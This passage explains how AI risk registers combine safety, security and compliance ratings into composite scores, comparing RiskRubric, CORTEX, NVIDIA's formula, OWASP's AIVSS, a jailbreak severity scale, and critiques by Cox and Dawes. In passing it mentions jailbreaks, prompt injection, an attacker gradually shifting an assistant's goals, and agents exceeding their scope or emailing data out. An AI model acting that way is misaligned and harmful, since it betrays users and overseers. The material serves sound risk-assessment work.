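Many faults, like the Hugging Face break-in, belong on more than one scale. Each row of a register has room for all three ratings, so a team doesn't have to choose one. Overlap does cause trouble when someone adds the ratings up. All three of entry B's ratings come from the same leak of order data, so a total would count the leak three times.

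Separate ratings also take time. A register with 200 entries needs 600 ratings instead of 200, and Bühl notes that coordinating safety and security ratings "costs meetings". Lautenbach and colleagues found a similar problem with HEAVENS, where analysts had to fully assess every threat, even if its impact was low. They suggest a quick first pass in which analysts estimate the impact and assume that remote attacks are easy and attacks needing physical access are hard. Analysts then fully assess the threats that look most serious.

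The shop could similarly ask whether each entry could injure someone, help an attacker or break a rule, and call in an expert only when the answer is yes or unclear. This would save a lot of time, but the person doing the first pass might not know that two cleaning products react with each other.

A more worrying objection is that a risk can end up with no team handling it. The security team might assume that the product team is handling the gas entry, while the product team assumes that anything dangerous belongs to security. Bühl describes a related problem in car companies, where a security analysis can contain a safety rating that nobody on the safety team knows about. Both problems are more likely if each team keeps its own spreadsheet. If the teams share one register and each entry has one owner, that owner can chase missing ratings and make sure the right people see each rating.

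Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025) go further towards integration in *The Unified Control Framework*. They argue that companies duplicate work by managing AI risks and legal requirements separately. They propose a common set of 42 controls, which are safeguards and procedures that can each address several risks and legal requirements. To test the framework, they mapped it to Colorado's 2024 AI law.

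This is a good argument for sharing controls, but a company can do that without combining its ratings. If the shop required staff to approve every refund above £50, that rule would reduce its losses, give fraudsters less to gain and bring payments back in line with the refund policy. The shop would need to set up the rule only once, and it could improve all three of entry D's ratings.

Other controls help with one problem but make another worse. Deleting old chat logs would fix entry C, but it would also remove evidence that staff could use to spot repeated refund fraud. After introducing a control, the shop should therefore check all three ratings for every entry the control affects. It should also check that shared controls keep working, because one failure can undo several improvements. For example, if busy staff began approving every refund without reading the request, entry D would again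 be a problem for safety, security and compliance.

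## How is a composite risk score calculated?

Separate ratings show what is wrong with a product but don't rank the entries in a register, so a manager with 200 entries and three ratings for each still has to decide which to deal with first. Many organisations combine each entry's ratings into a composite score to rank them. They may multiply, average or add the ratings, or take the worst one, and the choice can change which entry ranks highest.

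The methods differ most in how far they allow compensation, where a good rating on one dimension offsets a bad one on another. If a school averages marks, a pupil can make up for failing French by doing well in maths. In a driving test, however, a driver who goes through a red light fails even if their parking is perfect.

### Likelihood times impact

The most familiar composite multiplies two ratings:

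risk score = likelihood × impact

If both ratings run from 1 to 5, the possible scores fit on a five-by-five grid:

| | Impact 1 | Impact 2 | Impact 3 | Impact 4 | Impact 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Likelihood 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Likelihood 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Likelihood 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Likelihood 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

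Multiplying likelihood by severity makes sense when both are real quantities. A 10% chance of losing £50,000 costs £5,000 on average, and an insurer can compare that with other expected losses. The grid multiplies levels instead of amounts, so a risk that scores 20 isn't necessarily twice as bad as one that scores 10.

The grid has 25 cells but only 14 different scores, because several combinations give the same product. Organisations usually divide the scores into a few bands, often coloured green, amber and red, and attach an action to each band.

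*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) multiplies likelihood by impact for 29 kinds of AI failure. Discriminatory outcomes get the maximum score of 25. Prompt injection gets 20 (likelihood 5, impact 4), as do leaks of personal information (likelihood 4, impact 5). Breaches of data-protection law and other regulations get only 5 (likelihood 1, impact 5). The likelihood ratings are based on how often each kind of failure appears in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,200 reported events, so they may differ a lot from the likelihood of that failure in a particular product.

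The shop's gas entry has an AI severity of 5, so its score depends on how the team measures likelihood. If the team measures it per conversation, the likelihood level is 1 and the score is 1 × 5 = 5, near the bottom of the grid. If the team measures it per year, the level is 5 and the score is 5 × 5 = 25, at the very top.

### Weighted averages

A weighted average multiplies each rating by a percentage that reflects its importance, then adds up the results:

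score = (weight 1 × rating 1) + (weight 2 × rating 2) + …

The weights add up to 100%. One example of a composite score is RiskRubric, a rating system for AI products from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes guidance on cloud and AI security. It rates a model on six "pillars" and combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. Higher scores are better, whereas higher numbers on the shop's scales are worse. Reavis (2025) presented RiskRubric as a report card to stop developers from simply choosing the most popular or powerful model.

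The pillar scores come from tests. Testers compare the model's answers with trusted references, check whether it gives out personal data and try to make it ignore its restrictions. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026), the scores take into account an attack's impact, its likelihood and how often it succeeded in testing.

Catteddu (2026), in *RiskRubric Updates*, announced new weights in June. The Alliance removed the reputation pillar because it confused a vendor's track record with the behaviour of the model. In its place is "excessive agency", which covers whether a system stays within its scope and boundaries. Here is how an invented model would score under both sets of weights, if a high score for excessive agency means that the model does stay within bounds:

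| Pillar | Model's rating | Old weight | Old points | New weight | New points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | 70 | 15% | 10.5 | 16% | 11.2 |
| Reliability | 85 | 20% | 17 | 16% | 13.6 |
| Security | 90 | 25% | 22.5 | 20% | 18 |
| Privacy | 80 | 20% | 16 | 16% | 12.8 |
| Safety | 40 | 15% | 6 | 16% | 6.4 |
| Reputation | 95 | 5% | 4.75 | 0% | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 50 | 0% | 0 | 16% | 8 |
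| Total | | 100% | 76.75 | 100% | 70 |

The model's score falls by almost seven points although the model is unchanged. Its good reputation and the heavy weight on security used to raise its score, and it now loses points for exceeding its scope. A buyer who required a score of at least 75 would have accepted the model in May but rejected it in July.

In both versions, high scores in some areas can largely make up for low scores in others. A model with zero for safety and full marks for everything else would get 85 out of 100 under the old weights and 84 under the new ones.

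In the real calculation, the Alliance now also adjusts the scoring to the type of product. RiskRubric originally covered only models, but the new version also covers agents and the servers that connect models to outside tools. The Alliance has also added a confidence index, based on how many separate testing systems contributed to a score. Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk run the first three systems. The index shows buyers how much testing supports a score of 70, but it would still be high if all three systems missed the same problem.

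CORTEX, the framework from Muhammad and colleagues, combines a weighted average with the product of likelihood and impact. It first converts the product (L × I) to a number between 0 and 1:

U = 1 − e^(−k × L × I)

A value of 0.12 for the constant k reproduces the published results. For prompt injection, with a product of 20, U is 0.909. The framework then averages U with five ratings between 0 and 1:

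score = 0.35 U + 0.15 C + 0.15 G + 0.10 T + 0.10 E + 0.15 R

C stands for the sensitivity of the context, G for how closely regulators oversee the system, T for technical exposure, E for exposure to the public and R for residual risk. For a general-purpose chatbot, Muhammad and colleagues set these five at between 0.60 and 0.75, which adds 0.4375 to the score of every failure, so even a failure with a likelihood of 0 scores 0.438. Prompt injection scores 0.756, and the worst failure on the list scores 0.770. More than half of any chatbot score therefore comes from the kind of product rather than the failure. Muhammad and colleagues also repeat the calculation 10,000 times with slightly different inputs to see how far a score might move if the ratings were a little wrong.

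### Products of more than two factors

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also publishes AI models, multiplies three quantities. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, set out the company's formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The first bracket is NVIDIA's measure of severity and the second its measure of how hard the problem is to notice or foresee. The assessor chooses a value for each factor:

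| Factor | Possible values |
| --- | --- |
| Frequency | 1 very low probability, 2 low, 3 medium, 4 high |
| Duration | 0.5 transient, 1 intermittent, 2 permanent |
| Speed of onset | 0.5 gradual, 1 rapid, 2 instantaneous |
| Detectability | 0.5 easy to detect, 1 hard to detect, 2 latent |
| Predictability | 0.5 localised, 1 uniform, 2 random |

The lowest possible score is 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1, and the highest is 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64.

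NVIDIA illustrates the method with a model that users could trick into producing disinformation. Its risk falls from 49 to 5 after three safeguards. No combination of the listed values gives 49, so this number is probably just a placeholder, but a very similar case works. Suppose the disinformation is highly probable (4), permanent (2), instantaneous (2), latent (2) and uniform (1). The score is 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 1) = 48. The safeguards then reduce it as follows:

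- A filter that blocks harmful prompts reduces the frequency from 4 to 1, and the score falls to 12.
- A limit on how fast users can send requests makes the onset gradual, and the score falls to 7.5.
- An invisible watermark changes the disinformation from latent to merely hard to detect, and the score falls to 5.

The filter lowers the score most because the formula multiplies the other ratings by frequency. The disinformation is still permanent after all three safeguards, but its permanence now has little effect on the score. In general, a hazard with a very low probability can't score above 16 out of 64, however bad its other ratings are.

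NVIDIA's severity bracket covers how long a problem lasts and how quickly it starts, but not how many people it hurts or how badly. The sudden and permanent loss of someone's holiday photos would get the same severity score of 4 as a sudden death. An organisation could fix this by adding a factor for the kind of harm, which an AI severity rating measures.

Besides RiskRubric, the Cloud Security Alliance has a score that multiplies ratings for how critical a system is, how autonomously it acts, what it has permission to do and how far the effects of a failure would spread. The Alliance points out that because the ratings are multiplied, a small improvement in one can reduce the total considerably. For example, halving the autonomy rating halves the score, however critical the system is.

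None of these formulas includes a limit above which a company must not release a product, so the company has to set one itself. AI developers are generally vague about this limit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve developers' published plans for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria. Every developer scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. The grades cover only published plans, so some developers may have stricter unpublished limits.

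### An extended security score

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has developed the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to score flaws in AI agents. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March.

AIVSS starts with a flaw's CVSS score, which runs from 0 to 10, and adds points for features of the agent that could make the flaw more damaging. In OWASP's example, a flaw that exposes a database is dangerous in a simple reporting tool but much worse in an agent that can read the data, work out what it means and email it to a competitor.

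The calculation has two steps:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The sum covers ten features of the agent. Each feature scores 0 if absent, 0.5 if limited and 1 if fully present. Five concern the agent's powers: acting without human approval, using outside tools, taking on different identities, working with other agents and modifying itself. The other five are taking instructions in ordinary language, using information about its surroundings, behaving unpredictably, being hard to audit and remembering things between sessions.

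The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown that an attack works and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

One of OWASP's examples is an online assistant whose goals an attacker gradually shifts until it gives inaccurate results. The flaw scores only 2.1 on CVSS, which leaves a gap of 7.9 to the maximum. The assistant's features add up to 6.5, and the multiplier is 0.97:

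uplift = 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS score = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 = 7.08, or 7.1 after rounding

This moves the flaw from Low to High. Most of the score now comes from the agent's features, so OWASP recommends limiting what the agent can do and remember rather than focusing on the flaw itself. Strong safeguards would lower the score to 4.7, which is Medium.

AIVSS scores are much higher than CVSS scores when safeguards are weak. OWASP works through ten examples, all with a mitigation factor of 1. CVSS rates three of the flaws Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low, while AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High. The higher ratings may be accurate for poorly protected agents, but they give a team with ten such flaws less help in deciding which to fix first.

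The uplift is never negative, so an agent's limited powers can't bring the score below the flaw's CVSS score. Safeguards can bring it below that level, because the mitigation factor multiplies the sum of the CVSS score and the uplift. OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor, but in another of its examples, strong safeguards would reduce a flaw's AIVSS score from 9.9 to 6.6, well below its CVSS score of 9.4. OWASP chose 0.67 as the lowest mitigation factor by consensus and calls it provisional until organisations report how well their safeguards work.

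OWASP also warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, so the step from 5 to 6 doesn't represent the same increase in damage as the step from 9 to 10. It therefore tells users not to average scores across flaws, even though its own formula multiplies CVSS scores. It also tells them to treat scores in the same band as equal. A 9.4 and a 9.7 are both Critical and should get the same priority, while a 6.8 is Medium and a 7.2 is High.

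AIVSS has more factors than CVSS but the same limitation, so it could cover the shop's entry B but not the gas entry.

### A sum with a floor

Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks in mid-2026, after a dispute with the US government over how severe one jailbreak was. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), officials heard in June that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken Anthropic's newly released model Claude Fable 5, and the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic then withdrew the model from the public entirely.

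Anthropic has since made the model available again. On its draft scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), an assessor rates each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different targets or types of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn it into a working attack.
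- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find out about it.

The assessor adds up the four ratings, and the sum determines a provisional level:

provisional level = level for (capability gain + breadth + ease of weaponisation + discoverability)

The levels are 0 (None), 1 (Low), 2 (Medium), 3 (High) and 4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, so two jailbreaks at level 2 are together less serious than one at level 4.

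Two rules modify the sum. The first applies when the capability gain is zero: the assessor stops and assigns level 0, regardless of the other ratings. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be at level 0 because every scanner already detects the flaw, so attackers would gain nothing from it.

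The other rule lets assessors raise the provisional level but never lower it. If the sum gives level 2, they can choose 3 or 4 but not 1. This matters because low scores on some factors can offset a high score on another in a sum. A jailbreak that works on only one flaw scores zero for breadth, and it can score zero for discoverability if a trusted researcher keeps it secret, even if the flaw it reveals is in very widely used software. Anthropic gives a case like this as a reason to raise the level, along with jailbreaks that nobody can fix soon or that become more dangerous when combined with another.

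The rule also stops a company from downgrading an embarrassing report at its own discretion. The company can still choose low ratings for the four axes, though, and how much an attacker gains is partly a matter of opinion.

CNAS, a think tank, recommends that the US government use four similar axes when it assesses jailbreaks. One axis is whether a jailbreak works only for a single answer or also in long tasks that an agent carries out by itself, and none covers ease of weaponisation. CNAS says that higher risk needs a stronger and faster response, but it gives no formula for combining the four axes.

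### The maximum rule and minimum thresholds

The simplest way to prevent compensation is to use the worst rating as the score:

score = the highest of the ratings

A composite score can also be the highest of the separate ratings. The study of car operating systems combined its four kinds of risk this way. NVIDIA does the same in a quick assessment early in a product's design, before applying the five-factor formula. Staff rate the product from 1 to 5 for intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest rating becomes its risk category.

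On NVIDIA's scales, the shop's agent would get 1 for intended use because it works in retail, 2 for capabilities because it generates text, and 4 for autonomy if it acts by itself under human oversight. Its category would be 4, so a business unit leader would have to approve it after a detailed assessment. If the category were based on the average of the three ratings, 2.3, the agent would be in category 2, and the engineers would only have to document their test results. If the shop let the agent act without oversight or anyone's approval, its category would rise to 5, and an independent committee would have to approve it.

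Simkin and colleagues add that ordinary safeguards shouldn't lower the category. The part of a self-driving car that recognises its surroundings stays in category 3 even if it works perfectly. A company can lower the category only by restricting what the product does, for example by limiting a general-purpose model to the conditions in which the company has tested it.

Using the highest rating as the composite score is strict, but it gives a product rated 4, 1 and 1 the same score as one rated 4, 4 and 4.

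Minimum thresholds keep more of the information. The organisation sets a separate requirement for each rating, and a product has to meet all of them:

pass only if rating 1 ≥ minimum 1, and rating 2 ≥ minimum 2, and so on

Reavis suggests that when a developer wants to put a new model into a customer chatbot, the security team can use RiskRubric to check whether the model meets baseline thresholds for reliability and privacy, instead of looking only at the overall grade. On the shop's scales, where high numbers are bad, the equivalent would be a maximum, such as no rating above 3.

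Suppose a company requires at least 60 on every RiskRubric pillar. The invented model has an overall score of 70 under the new weights, but it fails because it scores 40 for safety and 50 for excessive agency. Raising its security rating from 90 to 100 would lift the overall score to 72, but the model would still fail until the developer raised both weak pillars to at least 60.

A company can also combine thresholds with an average, for instance by requiring 60 on every pillar and 75 overall. A high score on one pillar can then make up for a lower score on another, as long as both meet the minimum, so a model with 62 for safety could still pass if its security score were high enough. The company has to choose each minimum carefully, because a single point can decide whether a model passes. Repeated tests of the same model can also give slightly different results. The Cloud Security Alliance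 requires testing systems to produce stable scores only "within reasonable bounds", so a model close to a threshold might pass one test and fail the next.

| Method | Can a good rating offset a bad one? |
| --- | --- |
| Likelihood × impact | Yes, a low likelihood offsets a severe impact |
| RiskRubric's weighted average | Yes, in proportion to the weights |
| CORTEX | Yes, as in any weighted average |
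| NVIDIA's product of factors | Yes, and a low frequency offsets the most |
| AIVSS | Strong safeguards can offset a serious flaw, but an agent's limited powers can't |
| Cyber Jailbreak Severity | Yes in the sum, but assessors can raise the level afterwards |
| Maximum rule | No |
| Minimum thresholds | No, if the bad rating misses its minimum |

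## What does a composite score hide, and what can be said for it?

The shop has rated entries A to D on three scales, and a manager wants to know which fault to fix first. Four ways of combining the ratings give these scores, with higher numbers worse:

| Entry | AI severity, security, compliance | Equal weights | 60% AI severity, 20% each for the others | Equal weights, levels numbered 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | Highest rating |
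| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, toxic gas | 5, 1, 2 | 2.67 | 3.6 | 6.33 | 5 |
| B, leaked orders | 2, 5, 4 | 3.67 | 3.0 | 8.67 | 5 |
| C, old chat logs | 1, 2, 5 | 2.67 | 2.0 | 6.33 | 5 |
| D, improper refunds | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 3.0 | 4.00 | 3 |

With equal weights, entry A, the fault that can kill a customer, scores (5 + 1 + 2) ÷ 3 = 2.67. It ranks below the entry for improper refunds and ties for last place with the entry for old chat logs. If AI severity gets 60% of the weight, entry A comes first.

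### What the shop's scores leave out

Entry A ranks low under equal weights because of compensation, meaning that its two low ratings offset its high one. Yet the customer breathing the gas is in just as much danger even though a hacker has no use for it.

Compensation also means that a score can improve without anyone being safer. If the shop rewrote its policy to let the agent give household advice, entry A's compliance rating might drop from 2 to 1, which would lower the entry's composite score from 2.67 to 2.33. Making the advice one level less dangerous would lower the score by the same amount but take much more work.

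People choose the weights, and small differences in weight can change the ranking. If the security and compliance ratings share whatever weight AI severity doesn't get, entry A (the gas) overtakes D when AI severity has about 43% of the weight, and overtakes B at 50%. It would therefore rank third at 40% and first at 55%. Both weights seem reasonable, and no fact about the four faults shows which is right.

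The numbering of the levels is a choice too. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists several common ways to number five levels, including 1 to 5 and the doubling series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Both keep the levels in the same order, but doubling gives extreme ratings more influence on an average. Entry D, which has no extreme ratings, therefore falls from second place to last.

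Neither numbering is the correct one. The UK toolkit's money bands mostly grow four- or fivefold from one level to the next, which is closer to doubling than to equal steps, but nobody has measured how much worse a 5 for compliance is than a 4. As Krisper points out, addition and multiplication have no defined meaning on an ordinal scale, because the numbers are only labels for the levels. Writing the levels as 3 and 1 makes multiplying them look sensible, although nobody would multiply "high risk" by "low severity".

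The maximum rule avoids this problem because the highest level stays the highest however the shop numbers it. It gives A, B and C a 5 and D a 3, so the gas no longer ranks below the refunds, but it now ties with the chat logs. The rule treats a 5 for compliance as equal to a 5 for AI severity, although the shop never designed its scales to be comparable.

Scores with two decimal places also look more exact than they are. The gap between D and A under equal weights is 0.33, which is how much a score changes when one rating moves by one level. If the shop's lawyer gave entry A a 3 for compliance instead of a 2, A and D would tie.

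Double counting explains part of entry B's lead, since all three of its ratings come from one leak. The shop avoided this with entry A by leaving the injury out of the compliance rating. If it had raised compliance to 5 because an injured customer could sue, A would score 3.67 and move from last place to a tie with B for first, though the gas would be no more dangerous.

Finally, the score doesn't show who has to act. Three ratings from 1 to 5 can combine in 125 ways but have only 13 possible averages, and 18 of the combinations average 2.67. Entries A and C have two of those 18 combinations. Entry A needs an engineer to block advice on mixing chemicals and test the block, while entry C needs someone to delete old logs or a lawyer to rewrite the privacy notice.

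### Cox on risk matrices

The best-known criticism of composite scores concerns the risk matrix, a coloured grid of likelihood and severity levels. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) asked whether the colours rank risks correctly. He took the true size of a risk to be its probability multiplied by its severity, both measured as real quantities.

Cox set three conditions for a sensible matrix, which a blog on project management, Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), explains step by step:

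- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is truly larger than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a small increase in probability and severity can't move a risk straight from green to red.
- Consistent colouring: risks of equal size get the same colour, as far as a grid allows. Cox enforces this only for red and green and lets the cells in between vary.

These conditions rule out most ways of colouring a grid. For example, a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Suppose that probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, with three equal levels each, and that in the middle row a green cell sits just to the left of a red one. A risk with a severity of 0.65 and a probability of 0.65 is green, and its true size is 0.42. A risk with a severity of 0.68 and a probability of 0.35 is red, but its true size is only 0.24. The same thing happens along any shared edge, because lines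 of equal risk are downward-sloping curves, while the edges of cells are vertical or horizontal.

Cox proved that a matrix meeting all three conditions must be green along the whole bottom row (the lowest likelihood) and the whole left column (the lowest severity), with no red in the next row or column. With three colours, a three-by-three or four-by-four grid has only one valid colouring. According to Krisper, a five-by-five grid has two. Few organisations seem to check their colouring. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, describes a review in which most of the papers examined had inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

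The green bottom row includes the cell for catastrophic harm with a very low likelihood, because that cell contains risks whose probability is almost zero. If the shop measured likelihood per conversation, a matrix that met Cox's conditions would colour the toxic gas green, the same as an unlikely spelling mistake. A team that wants someone to look at every potentially fatal fault therefore needs a separate rule for severity, even if its matrix meets Cox's conditions.

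Even a well-coloured matrix is of limited use for ranking hazards. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Such matrices also put some pairs in the wrong order. Krisper repeats one of Cox's examples, which uses a US military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both count as frequent, but the larger leak counts as more severe. The standard therefore rates the leak High and the small spill Medium, even though the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

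### Worse than tossing a coin

Cox's most alarming result is that a matrix can do worse than chance when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the more severe hazards tend to be the rarer ones. His example is a two-by-two matrix. Hazards that are low on both scales are rated low, and hazards that are high on one scale and low on the other are rated medium. Every hazard lies on a line where

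frequency = z − severity

Suppose z, the sum of a hazard's severity and frequency, is 0.75, and each scale runs from 0 to 1, with "high" starting at 0.5. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 has a true risk of 0.14, the product of the two, but the matrix rates it low. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 and a frequency of 0.05 has a true risk of only 0.035, but the matrix rates it medium. Among all hazards with this sum, those rated low have a true risk above 0.125, and those rated medium have a true risk of 0.125 or less. Whenever the matrix ranks one of these hazards above another, the order is therefore wrong, while a random ranking would be right half the time.

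Real hazards don't lie on a neat line, but their severity and frequency are often negatively correlated. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain that organisations work hardest to prevent the most serious hazards, which makes those hazards rarer. An AI product probably follows the same pattern. For example, the shop's agent will often get a delivery date wrong but will very rarely cause a poisoning.

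Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on twelve infections that blood transfusions can spread, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, the kind of negative correlation Cox warned about. The matrix still sorted the infections correctly, and every infection rated medium had a higher calculated risk than every infection rated low. However, the low category was very broad, and its largest risk was about a thousand times its smallest.

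No real infection fell in the middle of the range, so the researchers invented four hazards that fitted the pattern in the data. Two of these showed Cox's error. They received a medium rating with estimated risks of 0.21 and 0.50, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 received a low rating. The researchers concluded that the problem is real but limited in practice, and that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

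Their test has its own weakness, because the "true" risks depend on severity numbers that the researchers assigned, from 10 for a very mild infection to 100,000 for a deadly one. With those numbers, the calculated risk from Epstein-Barr virus, which 90% of donors carried, is 900 times that from HIV, which about one donor in a million carried. Different severity numbers would give a different answer, and the study had no outside measure to check them against.

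### Why use a score at all?

None of this shows that an organisation would do better without a score. The shop has a limited number of engineers, so they must fix some faults before others, whether or not anyone has calculated an order. Without a formula, the order may depend on which fault somebody complained about most recently or which manager argues best.

Anyone who reads a formula can also see its trade-offs. The weaknesses of the shop's equal weights were easy to find because the weights were written down. A critic could work out that the gas moves to the top at a weight of 50% and ask the manager to defend a lower one. If the manager had read the entries and put refunds ahead of the gas without a formula, the critic would have no weight to question, and the manager might choose differently next week.

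People who use matrices in practice also value them for the conversations they start. Julian Talbot (2018), who advises organisations on risk, accepts many of Cox's criticisms but finds matrices very effective for getting timely results in a workshop and for presenting data. In a later defence, he objects that critics test a poorly defined matrix in isolation from its inputs, which he compares to judging a drug by the dose that kills laboratory animals. His objection is fair for badly defined scales, but it doesn't answer Cox's theorem, which also holds for well-defined ones.

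Boards and governments have another reason to want scores. A board responsible for dozens of products can't read 600 ratings for each. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder version of this problem that governments face. Society bears the combined risk from all AI companies, but each company measures risk in its own way, so nobody can easily compare them or work out the total. A shared scale would make both easier.

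A composite score would help only if everyone calculated it in the same way, and even then a board couldn't add the results up. An international standard on risk assessment, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote, warns that no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. It also warns that levels of risk are hard to compare across different kinds of consequence, which applies directly to a score that mixes injuries, break-ins and broken rules.

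### Dawes on simple formulas

The best evidence for composites comes from psychology. Robyn Dawes studied what he called improper linear models, which are formulas that add up several ratings using weights nobody has optimised. The weights might all be equal. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared such formulas with human judges in five sets of predictions:

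| What the judges predicted | Average judge | Equal weights | Weights fitted to past cases, tested on new ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a psychiatric patient was neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later opinions of students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
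| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | not reported |

The numbers are correlations between predictions and outcomes, so 1 would be perfect and 0 would be useless. Equal weights predicted better than the average judge every time. They also predicted better than fitted weights in three of the four comparisons Dawes could make, because fitted weights are unreliable when there are few past cases to learn from.

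The judges were often experts. The first row covers 29 clinical psychologists and 861 patients, and only five of the psychologists did better than equal weights. The fourth row covers a university's own admissions committee, although Dawes could check the committee's ratings for only 23 students. In another study, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt and were right 74% of the time on average. Dividing each firm's assets by its liabilities gave the right answer 80% of the time.

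Dawes explains this by saying that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining the information. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and then rated its overall severity. The overall rating didn't predict how long the patients lived, but the recorded features did when a statistical formula combined them.

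That study supports both keeping separate ratings and combining them by formula. It counts against a third option, in which a manager forms an overall impression from the separate ratings. Anyone who wants the shop to abandon its composite score should explain why the manager's impression would be better than the doctors' was.

Later researchers confirmed the finding about equal weights. John D. Cook's *Robustness of equal weights* (2013) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that a formula with equal weights is likely to predict new cases as accurately as one with fitted weights.

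### Does the evidence transfer to risk registers?

Dawes could compare every prediction with an outcome. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (Eight to Late, 2009) points out that organisations often use risk scores without this check. The shop could check some of its scores, for example by seeing whether the risks it scored high led to more complaints and losses. It would have to wait until somebody was hurt to check the gas score, and one injury would be weak evidence about the weights.

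Dawes did consider cases with no measurable outcome, and thought a simple formula was still better than intuition. His main example is a 1974 dispute in Denver over which bullets the police should use. Policymakers cared about how well a bullet stopped an attacker, how badly it injured the person hit and how much it endangered bystanders, but they couldn't agree on how much weight to give each. Researchers suggested equal weights and asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets. The top-scoring bullet was better than the existing one on all three counts, and the city adopted it.

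Dawes acknowledges in a footnote that Denver was an easy case in one respect. All but eight of the bullets were plainly inferior to some other bullet, so any set of weights would have picked one of those eight. But none of the shop's four faults is at least as bad as another on every scale, so their whole order depends on the weights.

Dawes also warns that weights stop being harmless when the ratings are negatively correlated. If two unrelated ratings X and Y have the same spread, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, so it hardly matters which rating counts double. If X and Y have a correlation of r, the correlation between the totals is

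(4 + 5r) ÷ (5 + 4r)

This falls to 0.5 when r is −0.5 and to zero when r is −0.8, where the two sets of weights give unrelated orders. The shop's ratings are even more opposed. From worst to best, the order is A, D, B, C for AI severity and exactly the reverse for compliance.

The shop's entries are invented, but real registers may well have the same pattern. A fault that is mild on every scale doesn't get an entry, so a listed fault that is mild on the first scale is usually bad on another. Dawes mentions a similar effect in studies of admitted students, where those with weak test scores often got in because of good grades. If real registers do have this pattern, equal weights are less safe for them than his table suggests.

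Dawes adds that the ratings must be standardised before they are summed, which means adjusting each scale for its average and spread. He calls equal weighting of incomparable variables "nonsensical" without that step. Registers rarely meet this condition. If almost every entry in a register has a security rating between 2 and 3 while compliance runs from 1 to 5, compliance will largely determine the order even though the official weights are equal.

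The biggest difference is that the weights in Dawes's studies were guesses about a fact, such as how well test scores predict grades, and later data could prove them wrong. The shop's weights express how much it cares about a poisoned customer compared with a broken promise about chat logs, so no future event could show that 60% was correct.

Dawes defends correlation as a measure of success because most social decisions involve picking the better options from a set, and a correlation reflects rank well. Ordering a list of repairs is such a decision, so his evidence gives some support to using a formula for it, at least among faults of a similar type. But the order alone doesn't show whether a product is safe enough to release, because the faults could all be harmless or all be deadly. A formula could also have an excellent correlation across 200 entries and still misplace a fault that kills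 someone.

### Estimating harm in real units

Some critics think both sides are using the wrong numbers. Krisper wants organisations to stop rating risks from 1 to 5 and estimate probabilities and losses directly. Analysts would give a plausible range for each quantity, run a simulation that draws thousands of combinations from those ranges, and plot the chance of losing more than any given amount. Managers would then compare the curve with the losses they are prepared to accept.

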